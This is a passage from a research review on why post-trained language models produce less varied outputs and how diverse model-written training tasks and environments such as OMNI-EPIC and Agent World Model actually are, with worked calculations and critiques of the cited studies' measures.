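The sign ∝ means that the values still have to be rescaled so that they add up to 1. Inserting the two-part reward gives a factor of exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is just π_ref raised to the power α/β. The result is

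π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out in the rescaling. Their shares are then proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to a power greater than one, which makes large shares larger and small shares smaller.

Suppose a base model would write a bridge task 60 percent of the time, a staircase task 30 percent and a ball game 10 percent, and all three are equally useful. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. The squares of the shares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing each square by this total gives about 78, 20 and 2 percent, and the effective number of kinds falls from 2.5 to 1.8. If β is only a third of α, the exponent is 4, and bridge tasks make up 94 percent. This can happen even if the raters don't care about bridges, because a slight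 preference for the familiar is enough when the answers are otherwise equal.

To check that raters prefer typical answers, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness score from HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with the odds rising 42 to 47 percent for each standard deviation of difference in typicality. In four other collections, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of these, so replacing human raters with a model may not remove the bias.

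This supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and raters may have preferred typical answers partly because they were clearer. The estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With β at 0.1, an α of 0.57 would give an exponent of 6.7. But for answers of 100 tokens, the same estimate is equivalent to a whole-answer α of 0.0057, which gives an exponent of 1.06.

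Preferences also can't explain all the narrowing, because much of it happens earlier. Zhang and colleagues followed the Tulu 3 family of models through training and measured the variety of its poems as 100 percent minus their mean similarity. The base model scored 45.4 percent, which fell to 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 percent after preference tuning. Supervised fine-tuning, which came before any preference tuning, therefore accounts for about 25 of the 35 points lost.

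### What models learn from sample answers

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the training stage that makes answers less varied in Olmo 3. Olmo 3 is an open family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage. The researchers sampled 16 answers per request on 15 kinds of task, including stories, summaries, mathematics and code, and used embeddings to measure how varied the answers were. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through the same three stages with different data. A third, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

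| Version of Olmo 3 | Variety left after sample answers | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (no such stage) | (no such stage) | 93% |

The figures are percentages of the base model's variety. Think lost most of its variety immediately, and Karouzos and colleagues connect this with its sample answers, which came from just two other models. Fine-tuning of this kind trains a model to match the distribution of its examples, so a model trained on narrow examples gives narrow answers. Instruct learned from more sources and lost more of its variety later. However, Instruct began as a copy of the fine-tuned Think model and then regained some variety, which makes the two harder to compare.

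Earlier work disagreed about which training stage reduces variety most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference tuning removed it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the stage differs between model families, which fits the idea that the data matter as much as the method. It also reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the distribution they should match, so narrowing is common but not inevitable.

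Researchers can occasionally trace a repeated idea to particular training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one stock pattern, built around the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the data used to tune an open model. Such patterns could also spread between model families if developers train on the outputs of each other's models. That would help explain the similarity between models, though Jiang and colleagues say its causes remain unclear.

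This kind of narrowing is easy to miss because the wording can become more varied while the content becomes less so. On story requests, the score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Averaged over all the tasks, the Vendi Score, which measures the effective number of different answers among the 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

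Some of the lost variety was worthless. A base model makes many mistakes, and different mistakes count as different answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers alone, for six tasks that a program could check:

- On requests with strict formatting rules, 83 percent of the narrowing remained.
- On mathematics problems, 57 to 64 percent remained.
- On two sets of programming problems, 38 percent and less than 10 percent remained, although a comparison of the programs' structure showed more repetition than the embeddings did.

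A developer who wants varied tasks could use a base model to write them, but the quality would be lower. Another model, acting as judge, chose the stories of Think and Instruct over the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. The drop in quality might matter more for environments, since flaws that leave a story readable may stop a program from running.

### What reinforcement learning adds

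Developers also train many models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The usual objective doesn't reward variety. If ten solutions each earn a reward of 1, a model that always writes the same one gets the same average reward as a model that uses all ten. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that maximising the average reward itself pushes models towards a few outcomes. A KL penalty can counteract this, but developers have to tune it carefully.

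Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, identify two ways that training with a KL penalty favours solutions that were already common. A common correct solution is more likely to appear in the sample the model learns from, which they call selection bias. When it does appear, its probability rises more than a rare one's would, which they call reinforcement bias.

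An example shows that selection causes most of the loss of diversity. Suppose a base model gives 30, 15 and 5 percent of its probability to three correct solutions and the other 50 percent to wrong ones. Training rewards each correct solution it observes, and β is set so that the reward multiplies that solution's weight by nine. If training observes all three, their shares after rescaling are 54, 27 and 9 percent. The most common solution gains 24 points and the rarest only 4, but their proportions are still 6 to 3 to 1.

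With 16 samples, the rarest solution has a 44 percent chance of never appearing, compared with 0.3 percent for the most common one. If it never appears, it gets no reward, and its probability falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent, while the other two solutions rise to 59 and 29 percent. It is then even less likely to appear in the next round of training.

Small differences in reward can have large effects too. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective produces collapse whichever algorithm is used to optimize it. They show that a weak KL penalty tends to make the optimal distribution concentrated. Under the formula for the optimal policy, if two answers start out equally likely but differ in reward by 0.2, and the penalty's weight β is 0.05, the higher-reward answer ends up e⁴,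 or about 55, times as likely as the other.

Such differences may not reflect quality. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores of reward models, which predict human preferences, with ratings from 25 people per answer. The scores tracked human ratings less well among answers that people rated about equally. Part of this drop is expected, because any correlation weakens when the answers span a smaller range of quality. Still, if a reward model gives equally good ideas slightly different scores for arbitrary reasons, training could discard all but one.

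Reinforcement learning narrowed Olmo 3 less than this theory might suggest. RL-Zero kept 93 percent of the base model's variety, and Think gained a little variety at this stage. The effect depended on the task and the reward. On school mathematics problems, Instruct lost variety equal to 37 percent of the base model's in the final stage. Among the RL-Zero models, those trained on whether their programs passed tests kept 88 percent, and those trained to follow instructions kept 99 percent.

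The RL-Zero models gave more varied answers than Think, but they solved only 50 to 61 percent of the school mathematics problems, while Think solved 93 percent. For Olmo 3, then, training on sample answers and preferences reduced variety more than reinforcement learning did, though pass-or-fail rewards for code reduced it more than the other rewards did.

### Why a higher temperature helps little

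Raising the temperature makes a model choose less likely words more often, so it seems the obvious remedy. In the typicality formula, if the model chose among whole answers, a temperature of 2 would raise the shares of 78, 20 and 2 percent to the power ½ and rescale them, which restores the original 60, 30 and 10 percent.

A higher temperature, however, affects every token the model chooses. It makes the model more likely to start a different kind of task, but also more likely to misspell a variable or leave out a bracket. Systems that write environments run the code and discard what fails, so some of the added variety would never reach the agent. Small errors matter less in fiction than in code, but Jiang and colleagues still avoided higher temperatures in their main test because these tend to produce incoherent text.

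The preference for one option can also be too strong for any reasonable temperature to overcome. A model gives each option a score, and if two options' scores differ by d, the odds favoring the higher-scoring one at temperature T are exp(d/T) to 1. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examined requests for which every option should be equally likely. More than 94 percent of calls returned the same option, and for some requests the scores differed by more than 14. At a temperature of 1, a difference of 14 gives odds of about 1.2 million to 1. Doubling the temperature still leaves odds of about 1,100 to 1.

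Tests on longer text gave similar results. In the min-p experiment, Jiang and colleagues used a temperature of 2 and a rule that excludes the least likely tokens, and most pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Yun, An and colleagues also found in *The Price of Format* that variety stayed low at high temperatures in story completion and other open-ended writing.

### The pull of the prompt

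Changing the prompt can produce variety that raising the temperature cannot, because the most typical response depends on the request. Zhang and colleagues argue that each prompt has its own most typical response. A request for one joke produces the most typical joke, while a request for five jokes with their probabilities produces a typical list, which can contain several different jokes. They based a remedy for repetition on this observation.

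Because of the same dependence, a prompt can narrow the output without anyone intending it. Chat models receive each request inside a fixed template that marks who is speaking. Yun and colleagues found that these markers considerably restrict what a model writes, even though they carry no information about the topic.

Worked examples should have a stronger effect, because they show the model what a suitable continuation looks like. A language model predicts text from the text before it, so after five environments with light grey platforms, it is likely to write a sixth with light grey platforms. This could explain why features of the examples reappear in the output of OMNI-EPIC and Eurekaverse. The experiments on wording and templates did not vary worked examples, so they do not measure how strong this effect is.

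An archive of tasks in the prompt moves the generator away from the task it would write by default. But the archived tasks are also examples, and the new task may copy their incidental features along with the skills they are meant to teach.

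## How varied are the tasks and environments that models have written?

The model-written task sets that researchers have measured cover many topics, but their tasks often share a few designs. The most detailed evidence comes from OMNI-EPIC, because its developers published the descriptions and code of many generated tasks. For larger sets, most evidence comes from text measures, which detect differences in topic more reliably than differences in what the agent has to do.

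### Clusters in a 200-round run

Faldor and colleagues ran OMNI-EPIC for 200 rounds without training agents and mapped the resulting tasks. They embedded each task's description and code, then used t-SNE to plot the embeddings as points on a plane, where similar tasks tend to be close together. Tasks in one corner of the map have the robot kick a ball into a goal, and neighbouring tasks add moving obstacles or moving targets. Elsewhere on the map are tasks in which the robot pushes or delivers objects to a target place, or crosses platforms and rough terrain.

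Faldor and colleagues say that some groups of tasks are variations of each other. In one group, the robot fetches an object and brings it back. It searches outdoors in Task 90, in connected rooms in Task 24, and on two levels joined by a ramp in Task 27, and in Task 102 it must fetch several objects. The researchers argue that such variations could make agents more robust. New terrain might well do that, but the differences they list also include the time limit, which is five minutes in Task 24 and three in Task 27.

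The settings vary more than the objectives. Faldor and colleagues print the descriptions of 14 tasks from this run, which they picked by hand from across the map, so the selection should show the run at its most varied. In six of the 14, the robot has to get a ball into a goal or onto a target. In another six, it has to bring or push objects to a particular place, such as debris to bins or dishes to tables. The other two involve dodging balls and jumping over gaps. The robot can therefore have a similar objective in tasks set at a building site, a restaurant and a conveyor belt. Moving things to a given place is a broad category that would also cover much human work, though, so this count doesn't prove that the tasks are too alike.

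Some of the variety also exists only in the task descriptions. Four of the 14 descriptions require the robot to pick things up, but it can only drive, turn and jump. The researchers counted every task as learned, so the run continued as if an agent had mastered these four.

Two separate runs produced a dodgeball arena, as Task 196 of the long run and Task 10 of a shorter run with training. Both runs started from the same three seeds, none of which involves dodging. A single coincidence is weak evidence, but it fits the general finding that a model asked for something new tends to return to the same ideas.

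### One bridge and its descendants

In the shorter run, one feature of a seed recurs in later tasks. The first seed is the rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps. Task 1 has a bridge without gaps, made of five red, orange, yellow, green and blue segments that move up and down. Task 4 combines the two, with gaps between six moving segments and purple as the added colour.

Task 9 puts a box on the bridge for the robot to push across. Its description mentions no colours, but its code gives the five segments the same colours, size and rhythm as in Task 1. The model therefore added the colours itself, probably by copying code from its prompt. The colours did not persist in every descendant, although the rest of the design did. In Task 7, the robot has to get a ball across a bridge that has the same dimensions and rhythm as the one in Task 4 but is grey.

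Other features recur more often than the rainbow. The table shows how often each one appears in the first 12 generated tasks that Faldor and colleagues print from this run.

| Feature | Tasks that have it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The place to reach, or the goal to shoot at, is straight ahead of the robot's starting position | 11 |
| Platforms, goals or obstacles move along a sine curve | 8 |
| The start and end platforms are 3 metres square and half a metre thick | 7 |
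| Two posts 3 metres apart form a goal | 4 |
| The bridge has rainbow colours | 3 |

The only task without a destination straight ahead is the dodgeball task, which has no destination. Some of this repetition is deliberate, because the retrieval step favours similar tasks and Task 13 is an easier version of Task 12, which the agent had failed to learn. But the platform of exactly three metres and the finish that is always straight ahead are incidental, since crossing a bridge requires neither. Some later tasks in the run do not have them.

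### How cell coverage works

To measure variety over whole runs, Faldor and colleagues use cell coverage, a standard measure in research on open-ended search. It takes four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each task's description and code into a vector.
2. A method called principal component analysis finds the two directions in which the tasks differ most, and reduces each vector to its position along these two directions.
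3. A grid divides the space between the lowest and highest positions into equal cells.
4. The score is the number of cells that contain at least one task.

The second step uses the tasks from all the systems being compared. A score therefore depends on which other systems were included, and scores from different papers are not comparable. Two tasks that differ only in one of the discarded directions also end up in the same cell.

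The scores also depend on the size of the grid. The main result uses a setting of 50, which would mean 2,500 cells if it refers to each side of the grid. On a grid of that size, 200 tasks placed at random would fill about 192 cells, and 200 tasks placed at random within a tenth of the grid would still fill about 138. A generator with a tenth of the range would therefore get more than 70 percent of the score. On a 10 by 10 grid, the corresponding scores would be about 87 and 10. Faldor and colleagues report that their result holds for other grid sizes, so the ranking of the systems doesn't depend on this choice.

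The OMNI-EPIC paper compares the full system with two weaker versions, one without an archive and one that neither asked for interesting tasks nor used a second model to reject dull ones. With three runs per version, the full system filled more cells than either, and the paper reports the difference as significant (p < 0.05).

They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the runs by score and calculates how often chance alone would separate the two groups at least as clearly. With three runs per group, there are only 20 ways to divide the six ranks. Even if all three runs of the full system beat all three runs of a weaker version, the exact p-value is 0.05 in a one-sided test and 0.10 in a two-sided one. A value below 0.05 must therefore come from an approximation, from pooling the two weaker versions, or from using more than one score per run. The full system may well have won every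 time, but three runs are too few to show much more than that.

The full system ran at temperature 0. If the version without an archive did too, its unchanging prompt would have produced nearly the same task each round, making it a weak baseline as well. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the archive and the interest filter add variety, but it does not show how varied the full system's tasks are by any outside standard.

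### Does the novelty continue?

Faldor and colleagues also claim that OMNI-EPIC keeps producing new tasks for as long as they could run it. As evidence, they kept a running count of tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent, that an agent eventually solved, and that a language model judged interesting compared with the tasks solved before. The count kept rising throughout the runs and ended higher than in the two weaker versions of the system. The comparison uses five runs per version, enough for an exact test to give a p-value below 0.01 when the groups do not overlap.

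The result has some weight because a task counts only if a trained agent succeeds at it, so a generator could not raise the count by describing stranger tasks that no robot can do. The rising count is also evidence against the simplest failure, in which the system soon proposes only rejected or unlearnable tasks.

But a language model judges which tasks are new, and this favours the full system because its tasks have already passed a similar model's test of whether they are interesting. One of the weaker versions had no such test and was not asked for interesting tasks. If the models share an error, such as counting a familiar bridge with a box on it as a new idea, the judge will not correct it. The runs were also short. The one the researchers describe in detail has 23 tasks, too few to show whether novelty would last for hundreds.

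Faldor and colleagues say they can't rule out that the generated environments resemble ones in the language model's training data, although they searched online and found no matches. They also present endless generation in longer runs as a hypothesis.

### A thousand applications

Agent World Model generates environments that are business or consumer applications, such as a shop or a booking service, where the agent reads and changes database records by calling tools. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pool of 1,000 such applications with 35,062 tools in total.

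The process starts with the names of 100 popular websites. GPT-5 proposes further scenarios from examples, and the pipeline then filters them in three ways:

- A language model keeps scenarios in which users create, look up, change and delete records. It rejects those that mainly involve reading, such as news sites.
- An embedding comparison removes near-duplicates. A new scenario has to stay below a similarity of 0.85 to those already in the pool.
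- Caps limit the number of scenarios from common categories, such as online shopping.

For each scenario that remains, GPT-5 writes ten tasks, then a database and tools that make those tasks possible. The duplicate filter runs on the scenarios before any of this code exists, so scenarios with different descriptions can still lead to similar programs.

Wang and colleagues report that embedding diversity stays level as the pool grows, and conclude that new environments keep adding new content. This does not follow if they measured diversity as the average distance between pairs, as they do when comparing generators. Suppose a pool has ten equally common kinds of environment. About 9 percent of pairs are of the same kind with 100 environments, and about 10 percent with 1,000. The average distance would hardly change, even though the last 900 environments added no new kind.

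Their other topical measure, the number of different categories, is more informative. It keeps rising as the pool grows, so at least some later scenarios cover new subjects, but most new scenarios could still fall into old categories.

A random sample of 100 scenario names that passed the filters includes three pet-sitting services (PawSitter, SitBuddy and WalkLoop), two merchant payment services, two managers of subscription billing, and two separate businesses with "Virtual Goods Marketplace" after the brand name. Twelve of the names contain "Hub". If the sample is typical, the full pool has around 30 pet-sitting services, though an estimate from three cases could easily be off by a factor of two. The sample also covers insurance claims, music schools and warehouse stock, so the pool isn't limited to a few subjects.

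Wang and colleagues repeated part of the process with two other generators, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model Qwen3.5. Across 100 environments from each model, the mean distance between pairs of environments was 0.34 for GPT-5, 0.31 for Claude and 0.35 for Qwen. They infer that the diversity comes from the pipeline's design rather than the model. The figures would fit equally well if all three models had similar habits. They measure how much each model's environments differ from one another, not whether the three models wrote the same ones. Similar figures would also be unsurprising if all three models worked from the same scenarios.

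Wang and colleagues also compared the environments' code and found even less overlap. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. The mean was 0.004 for the names of the tools' access points. Each environment has about 35 of these names, so one name is shared in every three or four pairs of environments. For all the words and symbols in the code, the mean was 0.183 and the highest value was 0.324.

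These scores depend heavily on naming. A shop might have a function called `get_product_by_id`, and a pet-sitting service might have one called `get_sitter_by_id`. The names count as completely different, although both functions fetch one record by its ID.

Wang and colleagues also compared the structure of functions using syntax trees, which represent how the parts of a program fit together. They found no cross-environment duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.5. This is surprising for 1,000 programs that use the same libraries and mostly perform the same four operations on a database. Perhaps the comparison is sensitive to names as well, or misses short functions.

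Some features are the same in every environment by design. The agent is already logged in, the tasks are meant to be solvable with the available tools, and the agent must list those tools first or the attempt ends with a penalty. Requiring the agent to list its tools is reasonable, but the other two choices leave out situations that a general assistant would meet, such as requests it should refuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they omit refusals and do not directly train behaviour around access rights. None of their diversity scores would reveal such a gap, because the scores compare environments only with each other.

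Some of the generated tasks are also unusable. In a sample of 100 environments, one language model acting as a judge found that bugs blocked 14 percent of the tasks, and a second found 11.5 percent.

### Fifty exercises that amount to eight

In *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025) had a language model write Python exercises for students and counted only the ones that worked. Each exercise has a description, a set of tests and a solution, much like a coding task for an agent. The researchers used 20 briefs, each combining a theme with a programming concept, such as cooking and loops. The open-weight model Qwen3-235B wrote 50 exercises for each brief at a temperature of 1.0.

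A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then checked which exercises were usable. It wrote a solution to each exercise, and the system ran it against the exercise's tests. Gemini also judged whether the exercise fitted the brief and contained enough information. Nguyen and colleagues found that the exercises that passed had a Vendi Score of about 8, so by this measure 50 exercises were as varied as eight completely unrelated ones. Telling the model to think step by step made no significant difference.

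This figure alone does not prove that the model repeated its ideas, because the exercises for a brief have to share a theme and a concept. A set of 50 exercises in which every pair had a similarity of 0.63 would also have a Vendi Score of about 8, even if no two exercises used the same idea. The dispute over baselines for language models' answers applies here too.

Human judgments also suggest limited variety. Three experts in programming education each sorted exercises on one theme into groups of similar ones. The model had written 50 exercises with the step-by-step prompt, and the experts sorted the usable ones into about nine groups. New groups became rarer as they saw more exercises, so another 50 would probably have added few new kinds.

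Nguyen and colleagues also tested a prompt that made the model brainstorm about the theme before it considered the programming concept. The resulting exercises had a Vendi Score of about 12. The experts, who did not know which prompt had produced which exercise, sorted them into about 16 groups.

| Prompt | Vendi Score of usable exercises | Groups formed by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | About 8 | Not tested |
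| Step-by-step request | About 8 | About 9 |
| Brainstorming first | About 12 | About 16 |

This contrast is the most direct evidence that model-written tasks can be more alike than the request requires. The model and the briefs were the same, so the briefs left room for at least 16 kinds of exercise, but the step-by-step prompt produced only about nine. The evidence is still thin, because all the sorted exercises were about one concept, variables, and because each expert saw a different theme, so Nguyen and colleagues could not check whether experts agreed on what counts as similar.

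### The same work in different words

Most of these measures compare text, either descriptions or code. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that you can't tell from text which abilities an environment trains, and they cite Agent World Model among the projects that measure diversity by comparing text. A booking system for pet sitters and one for restaurant tables use different words, but an agent could follow the same steps in both: search, check what is free, and create a record.

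Zhu and colleagues instead looked at what agents do. They assembled 200 environments with visual input, mostly puzzles and games, and recorded 40 attempts in each. A small model made half the attempts and a stronger one made the rest, so that the record would include both failures and successful strategies. GPT-5 then divided every attempt into small meaningful units, such as identifying the position of a target, and merged units that meant the same thing. After removing rare units, it separated the abilities essential to a task from auxiliary ones, such as formatting an answer.

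This produced 72 core abilities across the whole pool. A selection procedure then added environments one at a time, favouring those that brought new abilities and penalising those that resembled earlier choices or whose training updates conflicted with theirs. Thirty environments were enough to cover all 72 abilities. By this measure, the other 170 added no new abilities, although their rules and descriptions differed.

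The figure depends on how finely GPT-5 divides the attempts. If "path planning" counts as one ability, crossing a frozen lake and finding a route through a grid of numbers look alike, even if practice at one does little to improve the other. Two tasks can also require the same abilities but reward opposite outcomes. Zhu and colleagues took their pool from existing collections and do not describe it as model-written, so their result concerns how to measure variety and suggests that redundancy is not peculiar to model-written tasks.

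Text measures can also make the opposite mistake, rating tasks as near-duplicates when they call for different behaviour. In Tasks 5 and 6 of OMNI-EPIC's run with training, for example, the robot has to kick a ball into a goal that slides from side to side. The descriptions differ only in the rule that ends the episode. Task 5 runs for a fixed time, while Task 6 is supposed to end if the ball leaves the field or the robot takes too long to kick it.

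In the code for Task 6, however, any negative coordinate counts as out of bounds, and the centre of the field is at zero, so three quarters of the field is out of bounds. The ball starts on the edge of the remaining quarter, and the episode ends as soon as the ball rolls out of it. The robot earns reward for every step it survives, so it does best by keeping the ball inside that quarter. Doing so makes no such difference in Task 5. Even so, the two tasks would probably have nearly identical embeddings.

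### No tasks by people for comparison

In their survey, Li and colleagues describe a shift from building environments around existing tasks to writing them from scratch, which they say widens the range of possible environments. This is plausible as a claim about what generators could write. To find out how narrow their actual output is, researchers would also need to know what people write from the same brief.

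None of the comparisons of variety described here tests models against people given the same assignment. Faldor and colleagues compare OMNI-EPIC with reduced versions of itself, Wang and colleagues compare three generators, and Nguyen and colleagues compare three prompts. Three pet-sitting services in a sample of 100 could reflect a habit of GPT-5, but human developers also build many competing services for the same purpose. People asked to invent tasks for a robot that can only drive, turn and jump might also come up with many bridges, balls and obstacle courses.

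In a fair comparison, people would get the same seeds, worked examples and limits on what the robot can do as the model, and their tasks would go through the same filters. Judges who did not know the source of each task could then sort both sets by what an agent has to do, as well as by subject. The two sets would have to be the same size, because a larger set is more likely to include rare kinds of task.

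## Do agents learn less from tasks that resemble each other?

Agents usually gain less skill from extra tasks that resemble the ones they already have, but how much less depends on what the tasks share. An agent that repairs software learns more from a new code repository than from another version of a familiar one. The most detailed measurements come from He and colleagues (October 2026). The researchers discussed here all measured skill, meaning how often an agent succeeds on tasks it has not seen. If an agent could earn a high score by pursuing any of several goals, we cannot tell from the score which one it has learned.

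### Varying one thing at a time

He et al. trained language models with reinforcement learning and varied the number of distinct tasks, the number of distinct environments, and the number of attempts at each task-environment pair. To measure the effect of one quantity, they held the other two fixed. In their main experiments, on mathematics and coding, they increased each quantity 32-fold: tasks from 320 to 10,240, environments from 8 to 256, and attempts from 1 to 32.

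Every run that varied the number of environments or tasks had the same amount of training: 256,000 pairings, eight attempts at each, and 1,000 updates of the policy. Each environment appeared in 32,000 pairings when there were 8 environments and in 1,000 when there were 256. Any improvement from adding environments therefore came from spreading the same amount of practice over more of them. Runs with more attempts at each pairing did get more training, which gave attempts an advantage in the comparison with environments and tasks.

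### What a scaling exponent means

The researchers converted each success rate p into a loss, L = −ln p. The loss is 0 for an agent that always succeeds and about 0.69 for one that succeeds half the time. They then fitted the curve

L(D) = K · D^(−α) + L∞

where D is the quantity they varied, K is a constant, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large D became. The scaling exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. Doubling D multiplies that part by 2^(−α), so an exponent of 0.44 means that each doubling removes about 26 percent of it.

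| What increases | Exponent | Reducible loss removed by each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds, such as repositories or apps | 0.44 | 26% |
| Structures within a world | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15 to 17% |
| Attempts at the same task in the same environment | 0.11 | 7% |
| Content within the same structure | 0.07 | 5% |

The exponents for structures and tasks are too close to distinguish. The structure exponent also depends on the domain, and was 0.41 in mathematics and coding, where all the environments are versions of one Python server.

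The two exponents come from different experiments, although a new problem for a familiar server could seem to count as both a new task and new content. To vary only content, the researchers kept the structure fixed and raised the number of random seeds, which set details such as the starting state, from 8 to 256. Agents therefore gained from new problems but little from changes to these details.

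New combinations of existing options helped too. The researchers' generator builds structures from a list of 19 options, such as different tools and error messages, which allow 384 combinations. Agents trained on 16 environments that covered every option succeeded 27.8 percent of the time. The rate was 31.6 percent with 48 environments that covered every pair of options, and 34.5 percent with 256 environments. So a generator can still add useful variety after it has used every option once, but it needs new options once it has used all 384 combinations.

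Adding tasks brought almost no improvement when there were few environments, so a developer who has a model write thousands of tasks for a handful of environments may see progress stop early.

### Eight repositories instead of one

A simpler experiment by He and colleagues does not rely on a fitted curve. They kept the number of software-repair environments at 64, held the number of tasks and the amount of training constant, and changed only which repositories the environments came from. The sets ranged from 64 variants of a single repository to eight variants each of eight repositories. The test used 12 repositories that never appeared in training.

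Agents trained on environments from one repository solved 18.0 percent of the test tasks. The rate rose to 22.4 percent with two repositories, 25.2 percent with four and 26.1 percent with eight. In a similar experiment with phone-style apps, it rose from 28.1 to 36.5 percent. Every training set had 64 structurally distinct environments, so the number of environments can't explain the gains. This is the best evidence that resemblance between environments reduces learning.

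However, the repositories and apps already existed, while a generator wrote many of the variants. The experiment shows that 64 variations on one repository are a poor substitute for several real repositories, but not how much agents would learn from entire worlds that a model invented.

Most of the gain also came from the first few repositories. Going from one to four added 7.2 points, and going from four to eight added only 0.9. Four repositories may already provide most of the benefit, or the drop from 16 to 8 variants per repository may have offset part of the gain from adding more. The experiment changed the number of repositories and the number of variants together, so it cannot separate these explanations.

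Cost may keep developers from using more worlds. He et al. estimate that a new world is the best use of money only if it costs no more than about $40, and that a repository with working tests probably costs more. Generated tasks are a better purchase than generated structures because they help about as much and cost far less.

### Doubts about the exponents

Other figures in the same paper fit the exponents poorly. Before the main experiments, the researchers ran a calibration to choose the values they would hold fixed:

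- Going from 64 to 256 environments raised success from 28.1 to 31.2 percent.
- Going from about 2,600 to 10,240 tasks raised it from 27.9 to 30.9 percent.
- Going from 2 to 8 attempts raised it from 25.4 to 30.6 percent.

With an exponent of 0.41 and the fitted L∞ of 0.10, four times as many environments should have raised success from 28 to about 47 percent. In the calibration, adding environments helped no more than adding tasks, and adding attempts helped most, probably in part because it also meant more training.

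He et al. claim only that the order of the exponents is reliable, not their values. Environments ranked above tasks, and tasks above attempts, in all 21 combinations of model, training method and domain they tried, which supports the claim. The calibration still casts some doubt on the order, at least near the sizes they chose, but it does not affect the comparison of repositories.

### How many generated environments are too many?

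He and colleagues also mixed generated training data with data they call real, raising the ratio of generated to real in steps. They did this separately for environments, tasks and trajectories (records of single attempts, including the agent's actions and the environment's responses). In all three cases, success first rose above the level for real data alone and then fell.

| What the generator supplied | Ratio with the best result | Ratio at which success fell 5% below real data alone | Generated share at that second ratio |
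|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 2.4 | 9.4 | 90% |
| Tasks | 1.1 | 3.4 | 77% |
| Trajectories | 0.4 | 1.4 | 58% |

The 5 percent drop is relative, so a success rate of 30 percent would fall to 28.5 percent. The researchers also estimated the ratio at which success fell back to its level with real data alone. This was 8.5 for environments, 4.0 for tasks and 1.1 for trajectories. The 4.0 for tasks is inconsistent with the 3.4 for a 5 percent drop, because a falling curve has to cross the baseline before it drops 5 percent below it. The ratios are therefore approximate, but the three kinds of data differ by much more than this discrepancy.

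Agents did best when about 70 percent of the mix was generated environments, and their success was only 5 percent below the baseline when the share reached 90 percent. These results count against a blanket claim that generated environments are too narrow to train on, because agents should then have done worse as soon as such environments made up a large part of the mix.

The result comes from one model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), trained on mathematics and coding. That domain has a single world, so the experiment tested generated variations of a Python server rather than generated worlds.

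The word "real" may also be misleading here. The real pool had 256 environments, and He and colleagues report elsewhere that 256 distinct environments remained from 2,048 generator outputs in this domain. If these are the same pool, the experiment compared one set of generated environments with another. They also trained on synthetic mathematics problems.

It is also unclear whether generated environments replaced real ones or were added to them. In a related estimate that kept the total fixed, a generated environment was worth 0.71 of a real one when the mix was half and half. The values for tasks and trajectories were 0.54 and 0.34. On that estimate, an even mix should do worse than the same number of real environments, yet the curve for environments was still rising at an even mix. Adding generated environments to a fixed real set could explain the rise, but then part of the benefit could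 come from having more environments.

### Why running code might constrain the generator

He and colleagues explain the three ratios by how much something outside the model checks its output. An interpreter runs an environment's code at every step of an attempt, which limits how far the environment can depart from workable rules. The check on a generated task is weaker because the task only needs a reward that a program can verify, so its difficulty can drift. When a model generates trajectories from its own behaviour, nothing outside the model corrects them, and training can amplify its biases.

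A survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, draws a similar distinction between ways of simulating a world. A language model can predict in free text what happens after each action, but this does little to keep the world consistent. If the model instead writes the world's rules as code, running the code enforces them and replaces the model's predictions.

To test their explanation, He and colleagues embedded the states and actions from generated and real data and measured the distance between the two sets. Each doubling of the ratio increased the distance by about 37 percent for environments, 54 percent for tasks and 88 percent for trajectories. The distance grew fastest for trajectories, which were also the first to harm performance. But this compares three points, one method for each kind of data, and the methods differ in more than whether code runs.

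Their result for GenEnv fits less well. GenEnv uses a language model to simulate the environment, according to *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), but its ratio was 8.1, close to the 9.4 for environments written as code. This comparison is also uncertain, because He and colleagues ran all the methods with the same generator and filters, which may have changed how GenEnv worked.

An interpreter also checks only whether code runs, not whether it differs from earlier code, so three pet-sitting services can all pass. The explanation therefore accounts for why generated environments remain usable, but not for where their variety comes from.

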